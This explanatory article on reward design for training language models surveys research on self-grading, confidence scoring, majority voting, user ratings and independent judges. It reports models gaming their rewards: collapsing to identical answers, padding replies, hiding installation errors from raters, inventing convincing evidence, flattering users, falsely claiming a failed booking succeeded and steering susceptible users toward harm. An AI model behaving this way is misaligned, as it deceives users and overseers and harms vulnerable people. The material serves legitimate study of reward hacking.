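Self-grading is more likely to work when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right expression takes some search, but it can be checked with a line of arithmetic. The policy judged its own solutions in response to a separate verification prompt, and its verdicts served as the reward. The share of correct verdicts fell around step 200, when the policy seemed to be exploiting its own checking, then recovered and settled above one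 half. The policy's actual accuracy on the puzzles rose throughout.

An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two verification prompts. Its base version improved with only one of them. A self-grade can evidently be informative when the policy checks competently, but this result comes from one kind of puzzle with 4,000 training examples, and many verdicts were still wrong at the end.

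### Scoring stated confidence

If someone will eventually find out whether an answer was right, the policy can state the probability that it is right instead of a grade, and the reward can compare that probability with the outcome. Weather forecasters have long been scored this way. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

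The most familiar one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome $c$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, a reward equal to minus the Brier score has the expected value

$$-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

For a given answer, the policy can change only the first term, which is greatest when $q=p$. The best report is therefore the honest one, which gives an expected reward of $-p(1-p)$.

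But a policy also chooses its answer. Suppose someone asks it when the factory in the fire report opened, and its best guess has an even chance of being right. If it gives that guess with an honest confidence of 0.5, the reward is −0.25. If it answers "purple" with a confidence of 0, the forecast is perfect and the reward is 0. A reward made only of the Brier penalty therefore favours a deliberately wrong answer over an uncertain attempt.

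Adding 1 for a correct answer removes this incentive. The expected reward becomes

$$p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

which is $p^2$ under honest confidence, and $p^2$ always rises with $p$. The best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prove this as a theorem and show that the repair doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is proper too, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. The table gives the expected reward for honest confidence under three designs, using natural logarithms.

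| Probability that the answer is right | Brier penalty alone | Brier penalty plus 1 if correct | Logarithmic penalty plus 1 if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic penalty, answering "purple" earns more on average than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. A bonus of 5 for correct answers lowers this threshold to about 2%, but no finite bonus eliminates it. The theorem extends to any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties if the bonus is large enough.

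The combined reward weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. A policy that raises its chance of success from 5% to 10% gains 0.05 when only correctness counts, but only 0.0075 under the combined reward if it reports its confidence honestly. Going from 90% to 95% gains it 0.0925 instead of 0.05, so the combined reward puts more weight on questions the policy can already answer nearly every time.

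In practice, this didn't hurt accuracy much. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples to give the policy good reason to be unsure. They also tested the model on six other question sets. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, after sorting the answers into ten bands by confidence.

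| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training on correctness alone made the policy's confidence less reliable on unfamiliar questions, and adding the penalty made it more reliable. In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, the penalty reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

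The calibration error of 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, because the policy was right on 62% of HotpotQA questions and could have had almost no calibration error by saying "62%" after every answer. That would have given a Brier score of about 0.235, compared with the trained policy's 0.21. The trained policy's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It therefore learned somewhat more about how often it is right overall than about which answers to doubt.

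A separate model that learned to predict the policy's mistakes came close, with calibration errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. That design needs a second large model, but it keeps the policy's own statement out of the policy's reward.

A stated confidence is safer than a self-grade because the policy can't set its reward just by writing down a number. The reward also depends on an outcome the policy doesn't control, so the method only works for tasks that have one. For an essay or a summary, the closest substitute is a model grader's verdict, and a policy with honest confidence would then be predicting that verdict. In the fire example, it would be correct to report high confidence in the summary with the undeserved closing line.

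### Majority voting

When no answer key exists, a developer can treat the policy's most common answer as the key. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had their policy write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and extracted the final answers. A program then gave a reward of 1 to every solution that reached the most common answer and 0 to the rest. The assumption is that the policy's wrong answers vary, so the most common answer is usually correct.

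Suppose that on one problem a wrong answer has a probability of 0.45, the right one has 0.40, and various others share the remaining 0.15. He and colleagues work out where a KL-penalised update would take the policy if it continued to its optimum with the vote held fixed. The winning answer's probability $p$ becomes

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\beta=1$, this means multiplying the winner's probability by $e$, about 2.72, and rescaling so that the total is 1 again.

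| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| After one full update | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| After two full updates | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The expected reward has risen from 0.45 to 0.86, while accuracy has fallen from 0.40 to 0.10. If the two answers' starting probabilities had been swapped, the same arithmetic would have raised accuracy to 0.86, so the reward can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

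He and colleagues prove that if the same answer wins every vote and every update makes that answer more likely, its probability goes to 1. They call this *sharpening*, because the policy becomes more certain of what it already preferred. A single gradient step makes only part of the change shown in the table, and the same answer may not win every vote. With 32 samples, the right answer in this example would win the first vote about a third of the time by chance. Either answer can therefore end up winning when their probabilities start close together, but a large initial lead is nearly impossible to reverse.

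### Early gains and collapse

The method works well at first. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of problems and measured its accuracy on unseen competition problems. With two of the collections, training with voting matched the best results of training with correct answers. At its peak, training with voting roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with all three.

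On DAPO, the hardest collection, with 17,398 problems, accuracy rose as fast as it did when training used correct answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. As it collapsed, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The policy had begun writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. Its solutions therefore all agreed with each other, which brought the reward close to its maximum.

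The collapse is more extreme than the worked example, because the policy gives the same answer to every problem instead of becoming certain of its most likely answer to each one, which is often right. With 16 problems per step, the peak came about halfway through the first pass over DAPO, when the policy had seen hardly any problem twice. It could not have become certain of its answers one problem at a time, and had instead learned a general way to make its answers match.

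Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways of preventing this:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding back 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough to find a point close to the best for the other test sets too.
- They trained on the easiest third of the problems, chosen either by the original model's accuracy or by how large its majorities were. Three passes over these problems brought no collapse, and performance was close to that of training on all of DAPO with correct answers.
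- They took the votes once, from the original model, and used the stored results as labels throughout. Training stayed stable and did about as well as voting at its best.

The third remedy works because the policy can no longer change the labels it is rewarded for matching. If it agrees with itself on a new answer that differs from the stored label, it earns no reward. Many of the labels are still wrong, but training no longer shifts them towards whatever answer is easiest to agree on.

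He and colleagues found that collapse also depends on how many problems the policy trains on. In runs of 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They suspect that a policy can become certain about a few dozen problems without changing much else. Consistent with this, its KL divergence was about half as large with 32 problems as with 512. When they trained a policy on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong, it became certain of those answers but still improved on competition problems outside the set.

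### Five internal rewards

Voting needs final answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't apply to open-ended writing. Other internal rewards use only the policy's probabilities. He et al. compared four of these rewards against majority voting by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, after tuning the settings separately for each reward.

| Reward | What it measures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
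| Majority voting | Agreement with the most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Average distance of the next-token probabilities from an even spread | Slow decline |
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply | Replies became too short |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of the tokens in a reply | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | How little the next-token probabilities are spread out, on average | Repetitive text |

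The formulas explain the last three failures. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token reply has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token reply has a probability of 0.00003, so the product rewards brevity far more than good reasoning. An average can instead reward padding. If a 50-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.50 and the policy then repeats a phrase for another 150 tokens at −0.01 each, the average rises to −0.13, which makes the solution look far more certain even though it hasn't changed.

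Self-certainty and voting lasted longer, but the researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of replies per problem, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. With the most stable combination of settings, voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps. It collapsed sooner with larger groups of 32 replies per problem. Careful tuning therefore delays the collapse, but the developer still has to decide when to stop training.

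They trained 25 copies of the model, each on a single problem, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong and became more certain. In the other three, it changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

The timing of collapse may help in choosing a base model. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers, and measuring the time to collapse took less than a fifth of the computation. He and colleagues present this as a way to choose a model without any labels. But they define collapse as the point when fewer than 1% of a model's rewards match those that correct answers would give, so detecting it requires the correct answers.

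### What internal rewards achieve

These rewards can achieve a lot in a short run, despite their limits. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, which introduced the self-certainty reward under the name Intuitor, compared it with rewards based on voting and on correct answers. All three methods trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same 7,500 mathematics problems with the same settings. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of programming tasks.

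| Reward | GSM8K (mathematics) | MATH500 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval-O (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding self-certainty produced most of the improvement in mathematics without using correct answers, and it worked better on code than rewarding correct answers did. The researchers suggest that rewarding the whole reply rather than only its last line encouraged the policy to explain its reasoning before writing a program, which helped on unfamiliar tasks.

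Some of this progress comes from better use of abilities the model already had. Before training, a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters produced repetitive nonsense when prompted as a chatbot and solved 0.2% of the GSM8K problems. After training on self-certainty, it solved 71%. The reward contained no information about arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do most of it and learned to answer coherently. This makes the model more useful, but the improvement stops once the model fully uses the abilities it has.

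The same researchers found that the outcome depended on which model measured the certainty. When the original, unchanged model scored the replies, the policy learned within about 100 steps to append a second problem that it had already solved. The easy text raised the average certainty, the replies grew much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current policy scored its own replies.

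This is compatible with the success of Shafayat and colleagues with labels from an unchanged model, because the two designs freeze different things. The policy cannot alter a stored label, which is a fixed answer to a fixed question, but a frozen scorer gives a new score to every new reply, so the policy can search for text that it scores too highly. A frozen scorer therefore has the same weaknesses as an ordinary model grader. A scorer that changes with the policy is harder to exploit, but according to the evidence from He and colleagues, it only delays the decline.

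### Why wrong votes can still help

Sharpening alone can't explain all the gains from training on votes. If training only made the policy's most common answers more common, its majority answers would never improve. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied 66 difficult held-out problems on which Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority answer was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as drawing new samples would produce by chance.

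They attribute this to the policy learning from a whole batch of problems at once. Each update is the sum of small changes to the same parameters, one from each problem. In a batch of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's replies to it, so a wrong vote does little damage to its own problem. According to a first-order estimate, the combined update from the first training batch made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 problems with a wrong majority.

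What matters, then, is whether the wrong votes push in the same direction. If 256 changes of equal size point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum is only about 16 times as long as one of them. If they all agree, the sum is 256 times as long. Wilson and colleagues measure the part of the vote-based update that points away from the correct-answer update, relative to the latter's length:

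$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here $B$ is the number of problems, and $\varepsilon$ is the share with a wrong majority. The typical sizes of the errors and the correct changes are $s_e$ and $s_g$, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how much the errors and the correct changes, respectively, point in a common direction.

Suppose that 30% of the majorities are wrong, errors and correct changes are equally large, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to the measured value. If the errors are unrelated to each other, $R$ is 0.22 with 256 problems and 0.02 with 25,600. If the errors agree with each other as much as the correct changes do, $R$ is 0.35 with 256 problems and 0.30 with 25,600. Increasing the batch size cannot average out a mistake that the policy makes across all problems. The earlier distinction between noise and bias in repeated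 scores therefore also applies across problems.

To test this, they applied various rewards to the same replies from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The last column estimates how closely each reward's update would match the direction of the correct-answer update if the batch were very large. A value of 1 means the same direction, and sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Agreement with the correct-answer update |
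|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Correct answers, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct answers, some reversed according to the reply's length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.902 |
| Length of the reply | – | −0.415 |

The second and third rewards contain the same number of errors, but only the errors that follow a rule send training in the wrong direction. Majority voting agreed with correct answers about equally well on all five models tested. Self-certainty did worse because it favours the same kind of reply on every problem.

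The measurements leave out some of the problems where voting is most likely to mislead. If all 16 replies to a problem are wrong, scoring them against the correct answer gives them equal rewards and produces no update to compare with. Wilson and colleagues therefore excluded such problems, but voting still rewards the most common wrong answer to each of them. In the main model's first batch, the comparison covered 164 of 256 problems, though the 92 excluded problems also include those with only correct replies.

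The agreement is also between single updates. After 20 steps, training on votes had raised the policy's single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 by 24 points, close to the 26 points gained by training on correct answers. But the share of problems where the majority answer was right had risen by only 2.6 points with votes, compared with 9.9 with correct answers. Voting mostly taught the policy to give its majority answer on the first attempt. Training on correct answers did much more to fix problems that the majority got wrong.

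Twenty steps is far fewer than the hundreds after which the DAPO run collapsed, and the errors were already adding up slightly faster from step to step than unrelated errors would. The same account may also explain why a collapse would come later. At the start, the policy's mistakes differ from problem to problem and cancel. But the policy can make the same mistake on all the problems by giving every question the same final answer. Once it happens to do this and the votes begin to reward it, every problem in the batch pushes the policy toward that answer.

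## Rewards from human ratings and user behaviour

Human ratings can add information that a policy lacks, which the policy's own confidence can't do. But raters get much of what they know about the policy's work from the policy itself. A policy can raise its ratings without doing better work by changing what raters see, what they believe about what they see, or what they want.

### From a reaction to a reward

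To turn a rater's choices between two replies, A and B, into a reward, developers assume that the better reply usually wins, and wins more often the better it is:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(G(A)-G(B))}}$$

Here $G$ is the value of a reply to the rater, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the rater picks the more valuable of two replies. If $\beta$ is 1 and raters prefer one reply to another 75% of the time, the first must be worth ln 3, or about 1.10, more than the second. Developers fit the reward model so that its scores reproduce the raters' choices. With enough comparisons, the choices determine the value of every outcome up to a constant that doesn't affect training. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that this result assumes that raters see everything relevant.

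A thumbs-up rates one reply rather than comparing two. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained directly on such labels using KTO, a method that makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. Other systems learn from behaviour alone. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning generally use engagement, such as a click, as the reward for each step. People click on things they later regret opening, so a click is weaker evidence of quality than a considered rating.

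### What the rater sees

In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and a rater judges its work by reading a log. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log by adding a short instruction to its command. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed installation.

In this example with invented numbers, a successful installation is worth 6, skipping it is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user will have to discover it later. Half of all attempts succeed, and success always appears in the log. When the log shows neither success nor failure, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant skipped the installation, so the rater values that log at −1.

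| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value according to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the program | 0 | −1 |
| Installs it and leaves errors visible | 1 | 1 |
| Installs it and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Training on this rater's judgments favours hiding errors, and would do so until the rater believed that at least 80% of silent logs involved a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error in the rater's judgment. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which the rater values an outcome too highly, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which the rater values it too little. Averaged over everything a policy does, they give

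$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+\bar E^{+}-\bar E^{-}$$

where $J$ is the policy's true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is its value according to the rater. A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to another policy, if it has both a higher average overestimation error and a higher value according to the rater. In the example, hiding errors raises the average overestimation from 0 to 2 and the rater's valuation from 1 to 2.5.

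The opposite problem is *overjustification*, where a policy sacrifices true value to keep raters from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. In their software example, the assistant prints long logs that the user doesn't want, because the rater would otherwise assume it had done nothing. More suspicious raters therefore discourage hiding errors but may encourage unnecessary explanations.

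The paper proves that if the same events always produce the same observations, at least one of these problems must occur whenever the policy that looks best to the rater isn't truly the best. The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so by the equation it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see by modelling what the raters believe. In four small tests with a simulated rater, this produced the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Ordinary training never produced it. Even a perfect model of the rater can't always help. For example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant had set errors to be hidden, so developers can't learn from any number of comparisons how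 much the rater would mind the difference. Outside a simulation, developers would also have to find out what each rater believes.

### What the rater believes

A rater with all the relevant material may still misjudge a reply for lack of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes such mistakes more common. They used tasks with known correct answers so they could check the raters' verdicts.

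In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a model trained either on people's judgments of such arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. In the other task, a coding model of the same size wrote programs. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

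The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training. The evaluators didn't know which version had produced an output, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They had three minutes for each answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Incorrect outputs accepted, before and after |
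|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only the problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in which problems the model could solve don't affect it. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

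After training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote. A policy rewarded for actual correctness misled people much less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

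### A dispute over the training setup

The experiment is less informative about ordinary training than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward model, the policy chose the same answer, always A or always B, on about 98% of questions.

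They then repeated that training with the full passages, a newer Llama model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so the reward and true quality now improved together. They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but in a control run with the newer model and the passages cut again, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The change of model, or another of the smaller changes, must account for part of the difference. A rising reward with no gain in accuracy is still reward hacking under the broader definition.

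*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that truncated inputs are common in widely used training software, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check a long text. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the evaluators in their study had the passage.

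The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations, so the error rates remain evidence that people misjudged these outputs, but they don't show how often a well-built training run would produce such outputs. The programming result is better supported. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

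### What the rater wants

In a riggable learning process, an agent can influence what it learns about the right reward. A policy can also change people's preferences themselves. Even a perfect record of those preferences would then not determine which ones should count when judging the policy.

Carroll and colleagues describe the problem with a *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states and one reward function. A DR-MDP adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes everything that affects their judgments, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The total value of a history is then

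$$U=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $H$ is the number of steps. Before anyone can calculate this total, they have to decide which θ to use at each step.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially values each showing at −100, but the first one turns him into a believer who values each at +100. Suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories three times in a row.

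| Preferences used to judge each showing | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| His preferences at the time | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| His final preferences | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

The events are the same in every row. If showing Bob nothing is worth 0 to his original self, a system that maximises his satisfaction at each moment will convert him despite the initial loss. Engagement-based recommender systems have this kind of objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

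Planning over fewer steps removes the incentive in Bob's case, since one showing brings only the loss of 100. But a system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, which attracts clicks now and makes users trust the recommendations less later. Planning further ahead may avoid clickbait but allows the incentive in Bob's case, so no single horizon prevents both kinds of harm. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

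They compare eight standards for deciding what the system should maximise:

| Standard | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final preferences | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial preferences | Can prevent people from changing their minds, or make them miserable later |
| Preferences people would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that development, and can still reward unwanted influence |
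| Preferences at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Preferences at the next step only | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change the person |
| No worse than inaction by any set of preferences the person could come to have | May allow only inaction |

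(The last standard also rules out a policy if another permitted one is at least as good by every set of preferences and better by one.)

A system rewarded according to people's initial preferences can still have a reason to influence them. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will dislike it once he does. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there, even though he then rates every step at −10.

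The mathematics can't determine which preferences should take priority. Bob's numbers could also describe a child who hates the first piano lesson and is later glad to have had it, and many people would then side with the later preferences. Carroll and colleagues show that each of the eight standards fails in some example, but this doesn't prove that every possible standard must fail. They also assume that the system knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they change, whereas real systems would have to make these choices with less information.

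### Users who reward different things

User ratings can reward a policy for treating a few users badly. Suppose 2% of users give a thumbs-up to 90% of replies that encourage a harmful habit and to 10% of replies that advise against it, and the other 98% do the reverse. A policy that advises everyone against the habit earns approval 88.4% of the time, and one that encourages it in everyone earns approval 11.6% of the time. A policy that encourages the habit only in the 2% and advises everyone else against it earns approval 90% of the time.

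The gain of 1.6 percentage points would be easy to miss in an average, yet susceptible users now get the opposite of good advice. Training can still find this strategy if conversations contain some sign of which kind of user the policy is talking to, because the difference in reward is as large with susceptible users as with everyone else.

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on ratings from other language models that played its users. In the therapy conversations, susceptible users had backgrounds implying that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' backgrounds implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in conversations with them and treated the rest appropriately. This also happened when the backgrounds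 didn't mention gullibility.

The same study also covered the other ways a policy can change its rating. When a ticket-booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

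When 2% of users were susceptible, standard benchmarks for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and toxicity didn't reveal the targeting, and the trained policy scored the same as the original model. Such tests rarely include the cues that trigger the harmful replies. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the policy stopped lying about the purchase and began talking users out of it.

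These results depend on how the simulated users behaved, and Williams and colleagues call the smoking task's setup unrealistic. They tested no real people, partly for ethical reasons. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to find and exploit a small group of susceptible users if one exists, but not how many real users would reward harmful replies.

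Paid annotators are harder to target than users. A policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. A chatbot often has information about a user's opinions and problems from the conversation, and a memory of earlier conversations can provide more.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

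OpenAI's early assessment was that that reward and the other changes had each looked beneficial separately but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had also seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases. The company published no experiment that separated these causes, so the episode is good evidence that a commercial model became more sycophantic after such a change, but weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed.

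The checks before release had mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the checks measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

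The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users like being flattered, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the test. The expert testers' impressions were a more independent measure, although they were subjective and the testers hadn't specifically flagged sycophancy.

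By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user metrics looked good.

OpenAI published a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a few days before the full account. In it, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should discourage flattery that users come to resent, much as a longer horizon discourages clickbait. It offers less protection to users who come to depend on the flattery, because their long-term ratings may be high too.

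## Independent graders, audits and penalties

Developers who can't rely on users' reactions alone can look for graders whose mistakes differ from the policy's, or check some replies more carefully and take back any reward that wasn't deserved. Both approaches keep the estimate in the reward but make it harder for the policy to raise the estimate without improving its replies.

### Judges that answer first

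In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B write four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems in each of two rounds. The same model then judged the answers without an answer key, and training made the accepted ones more likely than the rejected ones. After training, the judge accepted 94% of the model's answers to new problems, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy did not widen.

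Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. A policy that is usually right gives the judge few errors to accept, so the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the policy's error rate. With normal reasoning, the policy started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points, although the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

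A judge that sees a finished answer can rate how plausible it looks without solving the problem. Telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject it when uncertain helped little, as it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then kept the policy's answer visible but had the judge write its own answer before comparing the two. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, or about one error in an audit of 128 problems.

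It matters that the judge solves the problem before seeing the policy's solution, because a language model's output depends on all the text before it. A judge that sees the solution first can follow it to the same result instead of working out the answer independently. If the judge has already written 42, a policy's answer of 45 clearly doesn't match.

This also gives a test of whether a judge is really working independently. An independent judge that accepts only exact matches lets a wrong answer through only when it makes the same mistake itself, so

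$$\text{share of wrong answers accepted}\;\le\;1-\text{judge's own accuracy on those problems}$$

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it worked alone, which puts the limit at about 7%. The judge told to recompute exceeded this limit by a factor of ten, so the policy's answer must have influenced its calculation.

Zhou also used the independent verdict as the training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and over three runs it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented hacking, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat in such short runs.

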